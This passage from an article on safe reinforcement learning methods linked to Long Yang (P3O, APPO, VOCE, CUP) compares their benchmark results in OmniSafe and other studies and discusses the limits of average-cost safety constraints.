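P3O needs neither the second step nor a changing Lagrange multiplier. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which lists Long Yang third of seven authors, subtracts a penalty of κ × max(0, estimated excess cost) from the reward objective. Below the limit the penalty is zero and P3O behaves like PPO. A finite κ is enough because the reward gained by breaking the limit is bounded. In the earlier example with a limit of two collisions, the first policy (50 grams of dust, six collisions) gains 10 grams over the second (40 grams, two collisions) for four extra collisions, or 2.5 grams each. With κ = 3 the first policy's score falls to 38, below the second's 40, but with κ = 2 it is 42 and the unsafe policy still scores higher. Zhang and colleagues proved the general version, in which κ must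 be at least as large as the biggest Lagrange multiplier at the best solution. That number isn't known in advance, and choosing a huge κ increases the worst-case error from using the old policy's states, which grows in proportion to κ. One version of P3O raises κ step by step, but Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed value generally worked well once they had rescaled the advantages to a common range.

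Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), presented at AAAI in 2023, keeps a moving price and tackles its delay. Dai, Ji and colleagues, with Long Yang third of five authors, explain in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a multiplier changes more slowly than the policy does. The agent breaks the limit while the price is still too low, then becomes too cautious while the price is still too high, and its cost swings back and forth. APPO adds a quadratic term that responds at once. If μ is the multiplier, σ the weight of the new term and φ the estimated cost minus the limit, the total pressure to reduce cost is

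max(0, μ + σφ)

With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the pressure is 1.0 at a cost of 30, 0.5 at the limit and zero at a cost of 20. It builds before the agent reaches the limit and eases as soon as the cost falls. Dai and colleagues proved that a finite σ is enough here too, and their algorithm raises σ when violations are too large. The idea is still in use. *PPO-EAL* (2026) combines PPO with a similar quadratic term for robot control, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says such a term damps oscillations.

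### Learning from fixed data, and sampling actions

All these methods let the agent make mistakes while it learns. VOCE, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, learns from a fixed set of past data instead, which matters when a trial could wreck a car. Because the algorithm can't try actions out, it may overrate those that the data hardly cover. Guan, Chen and colleagues, with Long Yang fourth of seven authors, therefore made VOCE's estimates for such actions pessimistic, leaning towards low reward and high cost. VOCE then calculates improved action probabilities, favouring high reward and low cost, and trains a policy network to imitate them.

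*Langevin Policy for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an ICML paper that Long Yang co-authored, generates each action with a numerical version of Langevin dynamics, which combines movement along a slope with random noise. Most safe RL methods instead train a network to output the action probabilities directly. Like the diffusion policy of 2023, the Langevin policy builds up an action over repeated steps. These steps take time, so the paper adds a second algorithm, Langevin Actor-Critic, to speed them up.

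## How well have the methods held up, and what kind of safety do they give?

In the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues trained robots on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten random seeds, and compared CUP with CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and two Lagrangian methods. Averaged over the last 500 rounds of training, CUP met the cost limit on all five tasks, and no other method met it on more than two.

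On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CUP had a return of 2,025.56 and a cost of 79.98, just under the limit of 83. FOCOPS came second with a return of 1,687.72, but its cost of 102.3 exceeded the limit. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return than CUP (35.58 against 33.38), but its cost was 54.91 against a limit of 24.5. CUP was the only method within the limit on that task. A few of the other methods' violations were tiny, such as on Humanoid, where FOCOPS exceeded the limit by 0.04.

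Yang and colleagues also ran tests in Safety Gym, a set of tasks from the AI company OpenAI in which robots move around hazards. They used only three random seeds, called the results "relatively complex" and left them out of the main results table. This gap matters because CUP has done much worse on such tasks in later tests.

### Later benchmarks

The most detailed later results come from *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an open-source library of safe RL algorithms. Long Yang is not an author, but three of his CUP co-authors worked on the library. Jiaming Ji, who shares equal credit for CUP with him, is one of its three core developers, and Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang also contributed. The team therefore had no obvious reason to make CUP look bad, and it reports checking its algorithms against the results in the original papers.

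OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, reports results on 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps. The tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym. In the six velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running but incurs costs for its speed. In the eight navigation tasks, a simple robot or a car must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

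| Method | Velocity tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 8) | Average navigation cost | Highest navigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 79 | 174 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 50 | 86 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40 | 49 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 34 | 47 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 33 | 56 |

CUP held up well on the velocity tasks, and its reward on Hopper was narrowly the highest of the 16 safe RL methods in the benchmark. On navigation, all five methods usually exceeded the cost limit, and CUP exceeded it by the most. Its worst result was on CarButton2, where a car has to press buttons. The cost was 173.68, about seven times the limit, and the reward was 1.49. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, had a reward of 21.35 and a cost of 312.64, so CUP's reward was 93% lower but its cost was only 44% lower. P3O got almost no reward on any navigation task and still exceeded the limit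 on every one.

The spreads are very large, so the exact counts deserve little weight. CUP's cost on CarGoal1, for example, was 36 ± 90. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means most results were low and a few were extremely high. Another set of runs could easily land under the limit of 25. CPO's cost on CarGoal2 was 33 ± 3, slightly but consistently over the limit. OmniSafe's published script uses five seeds but lists only the velocity tasks, so the number of seeds for navigation is unclear. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain CUP's overall result, because its cost was more than twice the limit on five of the eight tasks.

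CUP did better in a second set of tests, which Ji and colleagues ran with SafePO, a separate library. It met the cost limit on all six velocity tasks and 11 of 20 navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, CPO on eight and FOCOPS on seven. On CarGoal1, CUP's cost was 0.63 times the limit with SafePO and 1.4 times the limit with OmniSafe, so the code or the choice of seeds can change whether a method meets the limit on a task. But on CarButton1, CUP's cost was more than four times the limit with both libraries.

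Navigation is probably harder because more of the cost depends on chance. A running robot largely controls its own speed, while a navigating robot has to deal with obstacles whose positions vary, including some that move. Ji and colleagues also found that performance varies more on tasks with more randomness.

The navigation tasks can be done within the cost limit, however. A version of PPO in OmniSafe that ends a run once the cost budget is used up met the limit on all 14 tasks and earned more reward than CUP on all eight navigation tasks. Ending a run is easy in a simulator, but a real car can't always stop safely in the middle of a manoeuvre.

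### Violations during training

Final costs don't show what went wrong during training. OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines costs throughout training on four tasks with five seeds, and its results are favourable to both of Long Yang's methods. It reports that CUP's two steps keep the distribution of violations below the limit, and that P3O's costs swing less than PPO-Lagrangian's. But the analysis drops data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could remove the worst accidents.

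Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, reached a less favourable conclusion about CUP. They measured cost regret, which adds up every excess over the limit during training:

regret = Σ max(0, Jc(π_k) − b)

Here π_k is the policy after k updates. If the limit is 25 and three successive policies have costs of 30, 20 and 28, the regret is 5 + 0 + 3 = 8. The safe policy doesn't cancel out the other two policies' violations. These are the results for eight tasks, with five seeds and ten million steps each. C-TRPO is Milosevic and colleagues' method.

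| Task | CUP | P3O | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,161 | 11 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 4,720 | 228 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid velocity | 509 | 0 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper velocity | 4,850 | 14 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| CarButton | 23,726 | 12,134 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| PointGoal | 11,716 | 1,215 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| RacecarCircle | 4,775 | 1,368 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointPush | 3,210 | 832 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

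CUP had more regret on every task than CPO, the method it was meant to improve on. Its final cost, averaged across tasks, was also over the limit. It earned the most reward on PointGoal, 22.4, but its final cost there was 45.2.

P3O did much better here than in OmniSafe's table, with the lowest regret of these four methods on six tasks. Milosevic and colleagues point out that it achieves this by giving up reward, but in their figures the loss is large only on some navigation tasks. P3O scored 0.9 on RacecarCircle, compared with 27.6 for CUP, but slightly outscored CUP on Ant. Its final cost on Humanoid was 4.2, compared with 126.4 in OmniSafe's table, which is another reason to distrust any single result.

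### Two responses from 2025

C-TRPO builds the cost limit into the rule for how far a policy may move in one update. CPO measures that distance by KL divergence, and C-TRPO adds a second term that grows as an update uses up the remaining room under the limit. Suppose the agent has 5 units of room left. With the paper's settings, an update that the method expects to raise cost by 1 unit adds about 0.1 to the distance, and one expected to raise it by 4 units adds about 2.4. The method never allows an update that it expects to break the limit, because it treats the distance as infinite.

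This rule would prevent every violation if the costs were known exactly and the starting policy were safe. In practice the method has to estimate costs, and the regret figures show that it still breaks the limit. When that happens, it ignores reward and only reduces cost until the cost is below 80% of the limit.

These results also weaken part of the case for CUP. Yang and colleagues designed CUP to avoid CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. C-TRPO uses approximations of the same kind, and both it and CPO had less regret than CUP on all eight tasks. The approximations may still do harm, but they are probably not the main reason agents break the limit.

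Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) criticise both CUP and P3O in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that projection methods such as CUP often can't guarantee the best policy, take a lot of computation and do poorly in some environments. For the last two points they cite the APPO paper, which Long Yang co-authored. They object that P3O's penalty starts only after the agent has crossed the limit, so nothing encourages the agent to keep a safe distance.

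Their method, IP3O, replaces P3O's penalty with one that turns into a small bonus below the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty before weighting is:

x if x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

The bonus can never exceed α, so an agent gains little by staying far below the limit. But the bonus can still make the agent too cautious. For the vacuum cleaner with a limit of two collisions, an α of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 20, both values from the paper, make having one collision instead of two worth about 8.6 grams of dust. So the agent would rather collect 35 grams with one collision than 40 grams with two, although the limit allows two. Hazra and colleagues present a theorem that a large enough penalty weight leaves the best policy unchanged, but this does not hold in the example. They acknowledge in their supplement that the bonus restricts the reward the agent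 can reach.

Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with CUP, P3O and six other safe RL methods, using code adapted from OmniSafe. They report that IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two of three sets of tasks. On the third, which contains the navigation tasks, they acknowledge that IP3O often broke the limit. They present the comparison in graphs, without numerical results for CUP or P3O, and they used a different α for each set of tasks. Their training runs lasted 2.5 million steps, a quarter as long as OmniSafe's.

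### What the limit leaves out

An agent passes these tests if its average cost is below a limit that someone chose. The navigation runs last 1,000 steps. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, an agent can meet the limit while spending 25 steps of every run in hazards, or while spending one run in 40 entirely inside a hazard, as long as it avoids hazards in the other 39. Milosevic and colleagues list this focus on averages as a limitation of CMDPs because it makes setting limits on single runs or states harder.

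This kind of safety poorly suits the CUP paper's own examples, a robot damaged beyond repair and offensive recommendations. An average suits harms that a designer can trade off against each other, such as minor scrapes, but if a robot wrecks its arm in one run, 39 safe runs afterward don't undo the damage. Gu and colleagues describe a more suitable definition from Moldovan and Abbeel. It counts an agent as safe if it can get from any state it visits back to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes.

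For recommendations, someone first has to decide what is offensive and turn that judgement into a cost. The algorithm then keeps the average number of offensive items under the limit, but it doesn't count any that the cost signal misses. CUP can't correct a badly chosen cost or limit.

CUP also does not guarantee safety during training, since its theorem about cost offers little protection. An agent that starts from nothing learns which actions are costly partly by taking them. That is acceptable in a simulator, and all the results above come from simulators. Ji and colleagues warn that results in their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real-world uses, and that the tasks leave out some constraints that matter when people and AI systems work together.

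The CUP paper doesn't discuss any of this. On its NeurIPS checklist, Yang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had described the limitations of their work and whether they had discussed its possible negative effects on society. They gave no reason for either answer, though NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to do so.

### The wider field

The survey that Long Yang co-authored, which the journal IEEE TPAMI published in 2024, takes a broader view. Gu and colleagues organise the field around five questions, which they call "2H3W" for two "hows" and three "whats":

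- How can an algorithm find a safe policy?
- How much training data does it need?
- What progress have applications made?
- What benchmarks test safety fairly and thoroughly?
- What challenges remain?

CUP, P3O and APPO mainly address the first. Gu and colleagues say that few studies have examined the second and fourth, especially for industrial use. Long Yang's earlier work on sample complexity studied how much data ordinary policy optimization needs, but the CUP theorem doesn't give the number of runs needed to find a safe policy. According to the survey's discussion of benchmarks, a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe.

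One open challenge the survey lists is how to account for the safety of people, the environment and the robot itself when RL is used outside a simulator. Another is what an agent should do when every option harms someone, as in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one. A CMDP can represent such a choice only after someone has decided how much each harm should count. The survey also calls for standards for applications and more research on safety with several agents. It says that most RL applications so far are simulations that ignore safety, and that real-world use still has "a long way to go".

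Some of Long Yang's collaborators have since applied cost limits to language models. Their 2023 method, Safe RLHF, uses human judgements to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to be more helpful while keeping average harm under a limit. Juntao Dai, under the name Josef Dai, is the first author, and Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang are co-authors. Ji and colleagues list eight authors for the paper, and Long Yang is not one of them.
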